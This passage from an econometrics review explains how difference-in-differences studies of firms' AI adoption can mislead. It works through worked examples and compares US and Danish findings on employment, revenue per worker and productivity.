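About 90 percent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Sales rose by 7 percent as recorded use fell by 30 percent, so a researcher who measured intensity by query counts would conclude that AI harms sales. A more likely explanation is that salespeople stopped spending time filling a quota, though the data cannot separate this from better use of the assistant. The sales figure deserves some caution because it covers only eight branches, but it remains statistically significant under a method designed for small numbers of groups, and the Sun–Abraham estimator gives similar results.

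Where employers reward or require AI use, employees may submit pointless queries. These inflate usage counts and, if the vendor charges by volume, spending per employee. Few researchers can read the queries behind their usage counts, so most cannot tell how many were pointless.

### Upgrades and second tools

Firms often adopt AI in stages, for example by starting with a chatbot and later moving to a stronger model or adding a second product. If one regression includes an indicator for each stage, the coefficient on each indicator can contain weighted effects of the other stages, as the section on TWFE explained.

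Take the earlier three-firm example, in which the early firm gains 2 and then 8 percent and the late firm gains 2. Now suppose that the early firm also switches to a newer model in period 3, and that the new model adds nothing. With one indicator for adoption and one for the upgrade, the regression gives

upgrade coefficient = U + E3 − 0.5·E2 − 0.5·L3

U is the true effect of the upgrade, and E2, E3 and L3 are the effects of the original tool, as before. If U is zero, the coefficient is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 percent. The regression assumes that the original tool has the same effect in every period, so it attributes the gains from the early firm's growing experience to the upgrade.

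A better comparison is with firms that adopted the original tool on the same date and have not upgraded. Their gain would also have grown from 2 to 8 percent, so the estimate would correctly be zero. This comparison still assumes that, without the upgrade, the upgraders would have followed the same trend as the others. That assumption may fail, because firms that are doing well with a tool may be the first to buy the next version. The comparison also requires data on which version each firm uses. Vendors often replace the model behind a subscription for all customers at once, which leaves no firm on the old version to compare with.

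### Firms that stop using AI

Some firms adopt AI and later cancel. Suppose that 60 of 100 adopters gain 6 percent, while the other 40 gain nothing and cancel within a year. A study that still counts firms as adopters after they cancel, as Kharazian and colleagues do, would estimate an average gain of 3.6 percent. That is a fair estimate for firms that try AI, but it understates the gain for firms that keep using it. Dropping the 40 gives 6 percent, which overstates what a new adopter should expect, because nobody knows in advance whether a firm will cancel.

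The third option is to count firms as non-users again once they cancel. This works if the effects of AI end with the subscription, but they may last longer. A firm that dismissed its translators when it bought an AI tool will still be without them just after it cancels, and its lower headcount would then enter the comparison group. Firms may also cancel because they are in financial trouble, and a firm short of cash may cut its software and its staff in the same month. Reporting the first estimate alongside the share of adopters still paying at each event time would let readers judge how much cancellation matters.

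### Learning and better tools

Even with perfect dates and usage data, the gains from learning and from better tools remain mixed, and adding more cohorts does not separate them without a further assumption. Suppose the effect on cohort g in period t is, apart from a constant,

ATT(g,t) = a·(t − g) + b·t + c·g

Here a is the gain from one more period of experience, b is the gain from one more period of improvement in the tools, and c is the difference in gains between one cohort and the next for other reasons, such as the kinds of firms that adopt later. Now replace a with a + k, b with b − k and c with c + k, for any number k. The change in the predicted effect is

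k·(t − g) − k·t + k·g = 0

Every value of k fits the data equally well. This is because event time is exactly calendar time minus cohort, so the three variables are collinear. The problem is different from the one that arises without never-adopters, where the effects themselves are in doubt. Here it remains even if a study estimates every effect without error, as in this invented example:

| Gain in percent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
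|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted 2023 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Adopted 2024 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Adopted 2025 | – | – | 4 |

At least three accounts match all six numbers:

| Assumption | Experience, per year (a) | Better tools, per year (b) | Later cohort, per year (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts are alike | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tools did not improve | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Firms did not learn | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, existing users' gains would keep rising by 2 points a year under the first account, by 3 under the second and not at all under the third.

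The assumption that cohorts are alike is a strong one for AI, since the first firms to adopt were unusually technical. Sudden improvements in a tool are easier to distinguish from learning than steady ones. If a vendor gives all its customers a much better model on the same day, firms with one month of experience and firms with two years should improve together. A jump in every cohort on that date is hard to explain by learning, which should be gradual and depend on how long each firm has used the tool. Researchers can then measure the gain from that release, although the slower trends before and after it still mix learning with gradual improvements in the tool.

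## Why adoption dates are not random, and which firms to compare

Even if the adoption dates are correct, whether the parallel trends assumption holds depends on why firms adopted when they did and on what usually happens to firms in that position afterward.

### What firms act on

Some firms adopt AI because of lasting traits. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to administrative records and found that adoption depends more on a firm's capacities than on its performance. Adopters tend to be larger, with better digital infrastructure and more staff trained in science and technology.

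Among the US firms that Kharazian and colleagues studied, adopters were also growing faster than never-adopters. The median adopter's headcount had grown 6.0 percent in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6 percent for never-adopters. Venture capital backed 34 percent of adopters and 9.5 percent of never-adopters. Some of these firms may have bought AI because they were expanding or had just raised money.

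Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out which reasons for adopting are compatible with parallel trends. Let ω stand for everything a firm takes into account when it decides, such as its size, its latest sales or its hiring plans. Period 1 is before adoption and period 2 is after. They prove that parallel trends holds for every way of deciding on the basis of ω if and only if

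E[ Y_2(∞) − Y_1(∞) | ω ] = E[ Y_2(∞) − Y_1(∞) ]

ω must not help predict how much a firm's outcome would change without AI. If it does, at least one adoption rule based on ω breaks parallel trends. Another rule might preserve them by coincidence, but researchers rarely know the exact rule that firms follow.

The more firms know about their own future, the harder this condition is to meet. If ω could include anything, even future shocks, the condition would hold only if every firm's outcome changed by the same amount without AI, which is plainly false for headcount. The table applies the condition to some common reasons for adopting.

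| Why the firm adopts now | What parallel trends requires | Likely bias in the employment estimate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| It is large or has technical staff | Such firms would have grown like others without AI | Either direction |
| It has just had a good year | The gain neither fades nor leads to further growth | Downward if it fades, upward if growth continues |
| It has raised money to expand | The money would not have increased hiring | Upward |
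| It plans to cut staff | The cuts would not have happened without AI | Downward |
| It expects AI to be unusually useful | Firms with more to gain would have grown like others | Either direction |
| A vendor has cut its price | Firms that respond to the price would have grown like others | Often small |

New funding and planned cuts do the most damage, because they change headcount directly and at about the time of adoption.

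### When past results lead to adoption

A firm may buy AI after a good year because it has the cash, or after a bad year because it needs savings. Ghanem and colleagues show that when firms base the decision on past outcomes, parallel trends holds only if the outcome behaves like a random walk, apart from a trend common to all firms. This means the best forecast of a firm's position relative to the average must be its present position.

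Suppose instead that a share ρ of any such difference survives to the next period. The bias in DiD is then

(ρ − 1) × (adopters' baseline level − comparison firms' baseline level) + (mean new shock to adopters − mean new shock to comparison firms)

If a good year has put adopters 10 log points above the comparison firms and ρ is 0.8, adopters lose 2 points relative to those firms even if AI has no effect. The last part of the formula matters when firms act on news that has yet to affect their outcomes, such as a large order they expect to win. If growth tends to continue, with firms that hired quickly last quarter hiring quickly again, the bias is upward. The direction of the bias therefore can't be inferred only from the fact that adopters were already doing well.

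Ghanem and colleagues apply the formula to a US job-training programme of the 1970s. An experiment showed that the training raised annual earnings by $1,794. DiD, with a comparison group of 15,992 people from outside the experiment, gives $3,621, which is $1,827 too high. Trainees had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group in 1975, before training, and the estimates of ρ over the following three years are 0.60 and 0.70. The first part of the formula therefore gives a bias of roughly $3,700 to $4,800. If new shocks hit trainees as hard after 1975 as before, the second part subtracts about $2,000, which leaves a range of $1,600 to $2,800 that includes the actual bias.

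A pre-trend test would not have revealed the problem. Between 1974 and 1975, the two groups' earnings diverged by only $198, with a standard error of $280, because new setbacks had roughly offset the trainees' usual recovery. Stéphane Bonhomme's *Back to Feedback* (2025) explains why this can happen. The test detects a link between adoption and earlier changes in the outcome, but when firms react to past results, the bias depends on the outcome's level. If adopters were 10 points above their normal level in both quarters before adoption, the pre-trend is flat, and the decline toward normal begins after adoption.

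The size of the baseline gap therefore matters even though DiD subtracts it. Suppose adopters have half as many employees as the comparison firms, a gap of 69 log points, and such gaps close by 5 percent a year. Adopters will then outgrow the comparison firms by about 3.5 log points a year even without AI. Using comparison firms that are more similar to the adopters reduces the risk of mistaking this growth for an effect of AI. In the job-training data, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics halved the earnings gap and cut the bias to $642.

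### What firms learn before adopting

Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, studied decision-makers who plan ahead and learn from experience. Parallel trends can still hold when a firm delays because adoption is hard to reverse, waits for prices to fall or tries AI partly to learn how useful it is. They can fail when a firm learns from its past results how well it would do without AI, and adopts because those results were poor.

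In that case Marx and colleagues suggest bounds. They assume that, without AI, adopters would have had a lower outcome than never-adopters but would have improved more since the baseline. Suppose adopters' sales were 10 log points below those of never-adopters before adoption and 4 points below afterward. DiD gives a gain of 6 points, which is too high if some of the recovery would have happened anyway. The simple comparison after adoption gives −4 points, which is too low because adopters were the weaker firms. Under these assumptions, the effect lies between −4 and 6 points. This range is wide because we can learn little from the data about firms that adopt when they are doing badly. The bounds would not suit firms that adopt while expanding, because those firms would probably have had higher sales than never-adopters even without AI.

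Ghanem and colleagues show that when firms adopt because they expect a large gain, parallel trends holds only if the gain is unrelated to the growth a firm would have had anyway. But a software company with a long customer waiting list may well gain more from AI than a company with none, and it would also have hired more people without AI.

### Never-adopters or not-yet-adopters

Firms that never adopt AI can serve as controls for the whole study, and there are usually many of them. They are also unlike firms that have not yet adopted, which may already be changing their hiring as they prepare to do so. But a firm that still hasn't adopted AI after several years probably differs from adopters in ways that affect its growth.

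Firms that have not yet adopted AI probably resemble adopters more closely than firms that never adopt do. Comparing adopters with them addresses differences in who adopts but not differences in when they adopt, which can be just as serious a problem.

Suppose every firm raises money once, at a random date, and buys AI that month. It then grows by 2 points a month for a year, but AI has no effect on that growth. Firms do not grow before they raise money, and early and late adopters differ only in the date. The two groups follow the same path before adoption, but a year after the early group adopts, it is 24 points ahead of firms that have yet to raise money, and AI appears to have caused the gap. Those firms will grow by the same amount later, but by then they will have left the comparison group. Using never-adopters that do not raise money as the comparison group would give the same false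 result.

Both comparison groups also become less useful as AI spreads. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) report that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. They no longer consider the firms still without AI in 2025 a credible comparison group, so they study firms that adopted in 2023. The remaining not-yet-adopters are the firms that waited longest, and they may be more like never-adopters than early adopters.

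Using both groups is still worthwhile. If the estimates differ, at least one comparison is biased or the two measure effects on different firms. Agreement is weaker evidence that neither is biased, because a funding round that coincides with adoption would bias both in the same direction.

### How much a flat pre-trend proves

Researchers usually defend a comparison group by testing for pre-trends, but these tests often have little power. Suppose adopters' headcount was already growing 0.25 points a month faster than the comparison group's, and each pre-adoption coefficient has a standard error of 3 points. The coefficient for twelve months before adoption is −2.75 on average, and a test of that coefficient at the 5 percent level detects the difference in growth about 15 percent of the time. If the drift continues, it adds about 6 points to the estimated effect two years after adoption.

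In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) with samples of 1,000, a joint test for pre-trends missed a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 37 percent of the time. The paper also repeats Jonathan Roth's warning that relying on the test can worsen the bias. If a drift exists, samples pass the test only when chance hides it. For example, if adopters' headcount happens to be low in the baseline month, every coefficient is too high, which flattens a rising pre-trend and inflates the estimated effects after adoption.

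A flat pre-trend can also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that an observed pre-trend is the difference in trends that would exist without AI plus any change in firms' behavior in anticipation of it. A firm that would have grown 2 points faster than the comparison firms, but postpones 2 points of hiring until its AI system arrives, grows at the same rate as they do before adoption.

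Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth therefore proposed replacing the pass-or-fail test with bounds. As *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains, the idea is that the difference in trends after adoption should not be too unlike the difference before it. Let δ_t be the gap that would exist between adopters and comparison firms in period t without AI, measured from the baseline. One version limits its change in each period after adoption:

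|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M × (largest such change before adoption)

Setting M = 0 assumes exactly parallel trends, while M = 1 allows the drift after adoption to be as large as the largest drift seen before it.

Suppose a study estimates that AI raised headcount by 10 points after a year, and that the largest monthly change in the gap before adoption was 1 point. Setting M = 1 allows the gap to drift by up to 1 point a month after adoption, or 12 points over the year. The true effect could be anywhere from −2 to 22 points, before allowing for sampling error. The range includes zero once M reaches 0.83, so the study supports a positive effect only if the monthly drift after adoption was at least 17 percent smaller than the largest monthly change before it. Readers can debate whether that is plausible, which is more useful than knowing that the study passed a test.

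A noisy pre-period makes an ordinary test easier to pass, but it usually widens the intervals from the bounds, which is more sensible. The bounds still depend on the pre-period being informative. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that a small pre-trend gives narrow bounds even when the later violation is large. In the funding example the pre-trend is exactly zero, so for any M the bounds would show an effect of 24 points that does not exist. Where such a trigger is possible, researchers should base the permitted drift on what they know about the firms, such as how fast start-ups usually grow after a funding round.

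### Heavy AI spenders in the United States

Kharazian and colleagues work for the payments company Ramp and for Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles. They matched Ramp's payment records to Revelio's monthly headcounts for 21,559 firms from January 2021 to February 2026. Adoption again means spending at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

They then divided adopters by AI spending per employee over the first three months, using headcount from the month before adoption. They classed the top third as heavy spenders and the rest as light spenders. Their preferred estimates use the Callaway–Sant'Anna method and compare each group with firms that had not yet adopted but later did so with similar intensity, adjusting for sector.

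| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Mean headcount before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on log headcount, against not-yet-adopters | −0.006 (0.016) | 0.097 (0.022) |
| Pre-adoption coefficients that differ from zero | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Effect on log headcount, against never-adopters | 0.063 (0.011) | 0.118 (0.015) |
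| Pre-adoption coefficients that differ from zero | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Standard errors are in brackets. The estimate for heavy spenders corresponds to 10.2 percent, or between two and three extra people at a firm of 27. It is the average gap across months 0 to 24, although Kharazian and colleagues describe it as growth over the two years after adoption. The gap is 2 log points after three months, 7 after six, 19 after twelve, 28 after eighteen and 45 after twenty-four. The average is much lower than the later figures because more firms have data for the early months, so those months get more weight. If every month counted equally, the average would be about 19 log points.

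The estimates for later months also depend on few firms. To be in an intensity group, a firm needs three months of AI spending before the data end in February 2026, so the last usable cohort adopted in December 2025. A firm therefore contributes to the 24-month estimate only if it adopted by November 2023. For firms that adopted in November 2023, the only controls left 24 months after adoption are those that adopted in December 2025.

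Comparing adopters with firms that never adopt is clearly unreliable, as Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge, because adopters were already growing faster. The choice of control group also matters a lot. For light spenders, the estimated gain falls from 6 points to zero when later adopters replace never-adopters as the controls.

For heavy spenders, three of the eleven pre-adoption coefficients differ significantly from zero even in the preferred comparison. If there were no pre-trend, about one in twenty would do so by chance. But all eleven use the same baseline month, so an unusual value in that month could make several differ from zero at once. Judging the bias also requires the size and direction of the differences, which the count doesn't measure.

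A steady difference in growth that began before adoption probably cannot explain the whole result. Adopters would have to outgrow the controls by about 1.5 points a month to gain 19 points on them by month 12. At that rate, they would also have gained about 16 points on the controls over the year before adoption, and a gain that large should have been obvious.

A growth spurt that begins at adoption is harder to rule out. Heavy spenders are small and concentrated in technology and finance, and adopters overall are more than three times as likely as never-adopters to have venture capital. Kharazian and colleagues chose not to control for earlier growth or other firm characteristics because doing so had barely improved the pre-trends in earlier versions. But a funding round in the month of adoption would not show up in the pre-trends, so they are a poor way to judge whether such controls are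 needed. Comparing adopters with not-yet-adopters that raised money in the same quarter would be a better test.

The results by type of job do not show whether AI or new capital caused the hiring. Among heavy spenders, headcount rose by 10 log points in sales, 8 in administration, 7 in engineering and 6 in customer service, with no clear link to how exposed each job is to AI. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that cheaper software development makes it worthwhile to expand the whole company, but new capital would also lead a company to hire in every department.

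Heavy spenders initially paid about $400 a year per employee for AI, or 0.3 percent of their average salary of $126,000. Eighteen months later, their headcount was 32 percent higher than expected. A cheap tool can have a large effect, but spending this small makes other explanations, such as funding, more plausible, because AI may be just one of many things that an expanding firm buys.

Grouping firms by what they spent after adopting also creates bias. If AI costs $30 per user, a firm that stays at 20 employees spends $30 per original employee, while one that grows to an average of 25 in the first three months spends $37.50. Fast-growing firms are therefore more likely to count as heavy spenders. The controls are grouped the same way, but the early growth that affects their grouping happens after they have left the comparison group. The direct bias is probably small, since the estimated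 gap is only 2 points after three months, but firms that grow quickly at first may keep growing quickly.

The positive result is clearest in the information sector, which includes software and media. Heavy spenders there had 13 percent higher headcount, and none of the pre-adoption coefficients differed significantly from zero. But with fewer firms, the standard error on the main estimate is more than twice as large as in the full sample, so a pre-trend would also be harder to detect. None of the other five sector groups shows a statistically significant change.

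### Danish firms against their own trends

Bonin and colleagues reached the opposite result with official data. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 from Statistics Denmark's technology survey and tracked their monthly employment in a register of wage payments. Adopters already differed from non-users, so the researchers allowed for the two groups to have grown at different rates without AI. They fitted a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it beyond January 2023 and measured how far the firm's employment departed from it. The estimate is the adopters' average departure minus that of non-users in the same month and narrowly defined industry.

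Adopters were about 6 percent below trend relative to non-users after two years, and about 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which were about 15 percent below trend. Larger adopters showed no significant change. Firms hired fewer people instead of dismissing more, and wages did not respond.

With a single cohort and a group of non-users, the regression cannot put negative weights on later effects. But the method uses growth trends from two years of data to predict the next three. Suppose employment grew by 8 percent a year at adopters and 4 percent at non-users in 2021 and 2022, partly because of the recovery from the pandemic. If growth then halved in both groups for reasons unrelated to AI, adopters would fall 4 points a year below trend and non-users 2. The method would wrongly show AI reducing employment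 growth by 2 points a year. For an error of this kind to account for the whole estimate for late 2025, the extended trends would have to overstate adopters' growth, relative to non-users', by about 4 points a year.

The flat pre-2023 path in the June slides offers little evidence that the trends would have continued, although Bonin and colleagues took it as support for parallel trends. Subtracting a straight line fitted to each firm's data before adoption removes any steady difference in growth between the two groups, which makes the path roughly flat by construction.

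A second version of Rambachan and Roth's bounds suits this design better. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) describes it as a limit on how much the trend can change. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out that when the limit is zero, the gap between the two groups must continue in a straight line from its earlier path. The Danish method assumes much the same. If the difference in growth can instead change by up to m points each quarter, the error after h quarters can reach m × h(h + 1)/2, which is 78m over the twelve quarters to the end of 2025. An m of 0.15 would be enough to cover the 11 percent decline if all the changes went in the same direction. By the end, adopters would be growing 1.8 points a quarter more slowly, relative to non-users, than the old trends implied, which is a large change but a possible one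 for small firms after a boom.

The method also affects the size of the estimate, but not its sign. In the June slides, reweighting non-adopters to match adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and wages increased the estimated decline from about 8 to about 14 percent. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the exercise with annual balance-sheet data, the usual source for such studies, the confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 percent, so a study using only those data would not have detected the decline.

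The pattern across occupations is the best evidence that AI is involved. Employment at adopters fell about 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7 percent in others. A general loss of business would probably have affected all jobs more evenly. But a firm that had decided to run with fewer office staff might both stop hiring them and buy AI. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, because a single strategy probably determines both AI use and employment.

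Their industry results show why comparing firms within the same industry matters. Employment also fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but in an exact decomposition, adoption accounts for only about a quarter of this relationship. The rest arises because these industries contain more firms that are shrinking, whether or not they adopted. For example, if employment fell by 4 points more in an exposed industry than elsewhere, adopters' additional decline would account for about 1 point. A study that compared exposed industries with others and attributed the whole difference to adoption would overstate the role of adoption by a factor of about four.

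### Why the signs might differ

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Ramp customers, with adopters often in technology or finance | Firms in an official survey |
| Adoption | Sustained payments, starting between late 2022 and 2025 | First reported use in 2023 |
| Intensity | Estimated separately for light and heavy spenders | Any use |
| Comparison firms | Later adopters with similar spending | Non-users in the same industry |
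| Assumed path without AI | Same growth as the comparison firms | Firm's own earlier trend, adjusted for non-users' departures from theirs |
| Employment data | Online professional profiles | Wage payments |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a subgroup in the US study with all adopters in the Danish one. Weighting the US estimates by the number of light and heavy spenders gives an average gain of only about 2 log points. This average is more comparable to the Danish figure, which covers everyone who reported using AI.

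Both studies find an effect only among smaller firms, since the average heavy spender had 27 employees, but the effects have opposite signs, so firm size does not explain the difference. The type of business may matter more. A venture-backed software company can use AI to sell more products, while an established accounting practice with a fixed set of clients may need fewer junior staff.

The estimated effect can change sign for the same firms, depending on how we assume adopters would have grown without AI. Suppose adopters grew by 10 percent a year before adoption and 8 percent afterward, while comparison firms grew by 2 percent throughout. Ordinary DiD gives a gain of 6 points after a year, the difference between 8 and 2 percent growth. Comparing adopters with their own earlier trend gives a loss of 2 points. If fast growth usually fades, the true effect could be zero. The choice of assumption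 should matter less for the preferred US estimate, whose controls grew at a similar rate to adopters before adoption, than for the comparison with never-adopters.

The studies also cover different countries and periods, but results conflict even within Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records and found no effect on earnings or hours through December 2024, for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them. Their data end before much of the decline that Bonin and colleagues report, but they already find employment 6 percent below trend after two years, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two studies also cover different workers and define adoption differently.

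The most informative next step would be to apply each method to the other country's data. If heavy US spenders also fell below their own earlier trends, or if Danish adopters outgrew firms that adopted a year later, the choice of counterfactual would explain much of the conflict between the results. If the signs of the estimates stayed the same, the more likely explanation would be differences between the firms or in how they use AI.

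## Measuring output, productivity and employment after adoption

AI can change how much work employees finish, how much their firm sells, what it charges and how many people it employs. These outcomes need not move together, so an estimate for one can be a poor guide to another, even with correct adoption dates and good comparison firms.

| Outcome | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
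| Tasks completed | Chats resolved, code changes submitted, documents drafted | The extra work may be worse, or may never reach a customer |
| Physical output | Units produced | Most service firms have no natural unit, and quality varies |
| Revenue | Units sold times price | It rises with prices |
| Value added | Revenue minus goods and services bought from other firms | It still rises with prices |
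| Revenue per worker | Revenue divided by headcount | It rises with prices, outsourcing and longer hours |
| TFP | Output that labour, capital and materials do not account for | It depends on an estimated production function and usually on prices |
| Headcount | People employed on a given date | It counts part-time and full-time staff equally |
| Hours | Time worked | Firms often don't record it for salaried staff |

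Headcount also changes more slowly than hiring. If a firm stops hiring and a tenth of its staff leave each year, headcount is only 10 percent lower after a year. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, therefore uses data on hiring and departures as well as headcount.

### Revenue per worker without more output

Many firm-level studies measure productivity by revenue per worker, because accounts report revenue and headcount but rarely quantities. In logs, its change has three parts:

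change in revenue per worker = change in price + change in quantity − change in employment

In an invented example, a firm with 100 employees sells 10,000 machines a year. Each of the other rows gives a possible outcome after the firm adopts AI.

| | Machines | Price | Employees | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 10,000 | $2,000 | 100 | $20.0m | $200,000 |
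| More output | 11,000 | $2,000 | 100 | $22.0m | $220,000 |
| Higher price | 10,000 | $2,200 | 100 | $22.0m | $220,000 |
| Outsourcing | 10,000 | $2,000 | 91 | $20.0m | $220,000 |
| Less output, higher price | 9,000 | $2,200 | 90 | $19.8m | $220,000 |

Revenue per worker rises by 10 percent in all four cases, but output rises in only one. In the last row, output falls by 10 percent, and each employee still makes 100 machines a year.

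Using value added solves the outsourcing problem. Suppose the firm originally spent $8 million a year on supplies, which left value added of $120,000 per worker. If it pays contractors $1.08 million to do the work of the nine employees who left, value added per worker is still $120,000. But value added still reflects price increases. Dividing revenue by an industry price index removes only the average price change in the industry, so a firm that raises its prices faster than its competitors still looks more productive.

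### Estimating total factor productivity

TFP also takes account of capital and materials, but researchers have to estimate it before they can compare adopters with other firms. A common starting point is a production function in logs:

y_it = λ·l_it + κ·k_it + z_it + u_it

y is output (or value added, so that materials can be left out), l is labour, k is capital, z is productivity and u is noise. The coefficients λ and κ are the percentages by which output rises when labour and capital, respectively, rise by 1 percent.

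The first step is to estimate λ and κ. An ordinary regression tends to overstate λ, because firms that know they are productive hire more people, and the regression credits labour with some of what productivity contributed. The usual remedy infers productivity from a decision that responds to it, such as how much material a firm buys, and assumes that productivity evolves from its own past value:

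z_it = g(z_i,t−1) + v_it

The term v is news that arrives in period t. Firms usually decide on this year's capital before they learn this year's news, so capital should be unrelated to v, which helps to identify κ. The second step subtracts the estimated contributions of labour and capital from output, leaving productivity plus noise. The third step compares the change in this remainder at adopters with the change at other firms.

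In a 2013 study of whether exporting makes firms more productive, Jan De Loecker pointed out that these steps are inconsistent if the equation for z leaves out the activity under study. For AI, the first step would assume that adoption has no effect on how productivity evolves, and the third would test whether it does. Leaving adoption out also biases the estimates. If AI raises productivity, its effect ends up in v. If adopters also have more capital, then capital is correlated with v, and the regression attributes part of AI's contribution to capital.

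The size of the resulting error follows from the way the second step recovers productivity. With hats for estimated coefficients,

estimated effect = true effect − (λ̂ − λ) × DiD in labour − (κ̂ − κ) × DiD in capital

Suppose AI raises productivity by 5 percent, κ is 0.3 but is estimated at 0.4, and adopters' capital grows by 20 log points more than the comparison firms'. The estimated effect is then 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 3 percent. Errors in λ also bias the estimate, and the direction of the bias depends on whether employment rises or falls. If λ̂ is 0.1 too high, the estimated TFP effect is 1 point too low for adopters whose employment rises by 10 log points and 0.8 points too high for adopters whose employment falls by 8.

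De Loecker's remedy is to include the activity in the equation for productivity. In a simple version for AI,

z_it = ρ·z_i,t−1 + θ·D_it + v_it

D is the adoption indicator, θ is the percentage effect of adoption on productivity in the first period, and ρ is the share of productivity that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 0.8 and θ is 1, adoption raises productivity by 1 percent in the first period, 1.8 percent in the second, 2.44 percent in the third and 5 percent in the long run. Reporting θ alone would then show only one fifth of the long-run effect.

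Later work by Zhiyuan Chen, Moyu Liao and Karl Schurter studies the same problem for firms that adopt digital technology. Adding one term may not be enough, because it makes all adopters follow the same path. AI could also change λ and κ, for example by letting a firm produce as much with fewer people and more software. If the production function has fixed coefficients, part of that change would appear as productivity. The added term also doesn't help with firms that adopt because of good news. Their adoption is correlated with v, so θ includes the effect of the news.

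### Prices and markups

Most studies of TFP use revenue in place of output, so prices enter the estimate. Suppose a firm has to cut its price by 1/η percent to sell 1 percent more. In logs, with d for the strength of demand for its products, its revenue is

r = (1 − 1/η)·(λ·l + κ·k + z) + d

If η is 4, AI that raises physical productivity by 8 percent raises revenue-based TFP by only 6 percent, because the firm has to lower its price to sell the extra output. An advertising tool that raised d by 6 percent without changing physical productivity would also raise revenue-based TFP by 6 percent.

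Changes in a firm's markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit, also distort revenue-based TFP. A firm that uses AI to find customers who will pay 6 percent more can raise its markup and its revenue-based TFP by 6 percent without changing how it makes its products. A competitor that uses AI to cut costs and passes the savings on to customers may show no gain in revenue-based TFP.

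These distinctions matter for AI because many firms use it to help sell their products. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked US finance executives how AI had changed their firms' revenue, employment and capital, and used the answers to break down growth in revenue per worker. More capital per worker accounted for about 15 percent of the growth. The rest was revenue-based TFP, which they note may combine real gains in efficiency with changes in markups and in the use of materials and services. Revenue-based TFP was higher at firms that invested in AI to develop products or reach customers, but investing in AI to cut labour costs had no clear association with it. A good part of the measured gain may therefore come from stronger demand, which benefits the firm but doesn't mean that it produces more from the same inputs.

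### Growth rates and zeros

Whether a study measures an outcome in levels or growth rates also changes what it estimates. Rice and Guerrini's earnings-call study, for instance, uses annual growth rates. Suppose AI raises output by 6 percent once, at adoption. In levels, the effect is 6 percent in every later quarter. In year-on-year growth, it is 6 points for four quarters and then zero, because both quarters being compared then include AI. The average effect on growth is 3 points over two years and 2 points over three. A reader who took the 2 points for a permanent increase in growth would expect a gain of more than 20 percent after a decade, when the true gain is still 6 percent.

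Using growth rates also changes the parallel-trends assumption. Adopters may grow faster than comparison firms throughout, as long as the difference in growth rates would have stayed the same without AI. The Danish study used an assumption close to this one.

Zeros cause a different problem. Many firms have no AI product, no patents or no new hires in a given month, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Researchers often use log(1 + y) instead. Suppose half of all adopters go from no online sales to $50,000 a year, while the other half stay at $1 million. Total online sales rise by 5 percent, but the average change in log(1 + y) depends on the unit:

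| Unit for sales | Average change in log(1 + y) |
|---|---|
| Dollars | 5.41 |
| Thousands of dollars | 1.97 |
| Millions of dollars | 0.02 |

Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth proved that when a treatment moves some firms from zero to a positive value of an outcome y, a researcher can make the average effect on log(1 + y) any size by changing the unit of y. The effect therefore can't be interpreted as a percentage. Even without zeros, adding one distorts changes in small counts. A rise from one hire to two is 69 log points, but only 41 when measured with log(1 + y).

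Dropping the zeros leaves out the firms that AI brought into the market. It is better to report separately how many firms moved above zero and how much the others changed, or to estimate the percentage change in the mean, which is 5 percent here. A Poisson regression estimates this percentage change, but firms with large sales dominate the result.

### Coding tools at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows AI's effects at software companies from code to finished work and employment. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It combines personnel records, code changes, task lists, calendars and use of three AI tools: GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

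Chen and Stratton separate coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, from agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They compare firms that adopted early with those that adopted late or not at all.

Chen and Stratton use procurement delays to argue for parallel trends. Before buying an AI tool, a firm gathers information, obtains security and legal approval and runs a small pilot. How long this takes varies a lot between firms, and Chen and Stratton consider it plausible that the delay is unrelated to a firm's growth. This is more convincing than assuming that adoption itself is random, but a budget freeze can both delay a purchase and slow hiring, and a fast-growing start-up may skip most of the approvals. Procurement delays also give little reason to expect parallel trends in firms that never decided to buy.

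| | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
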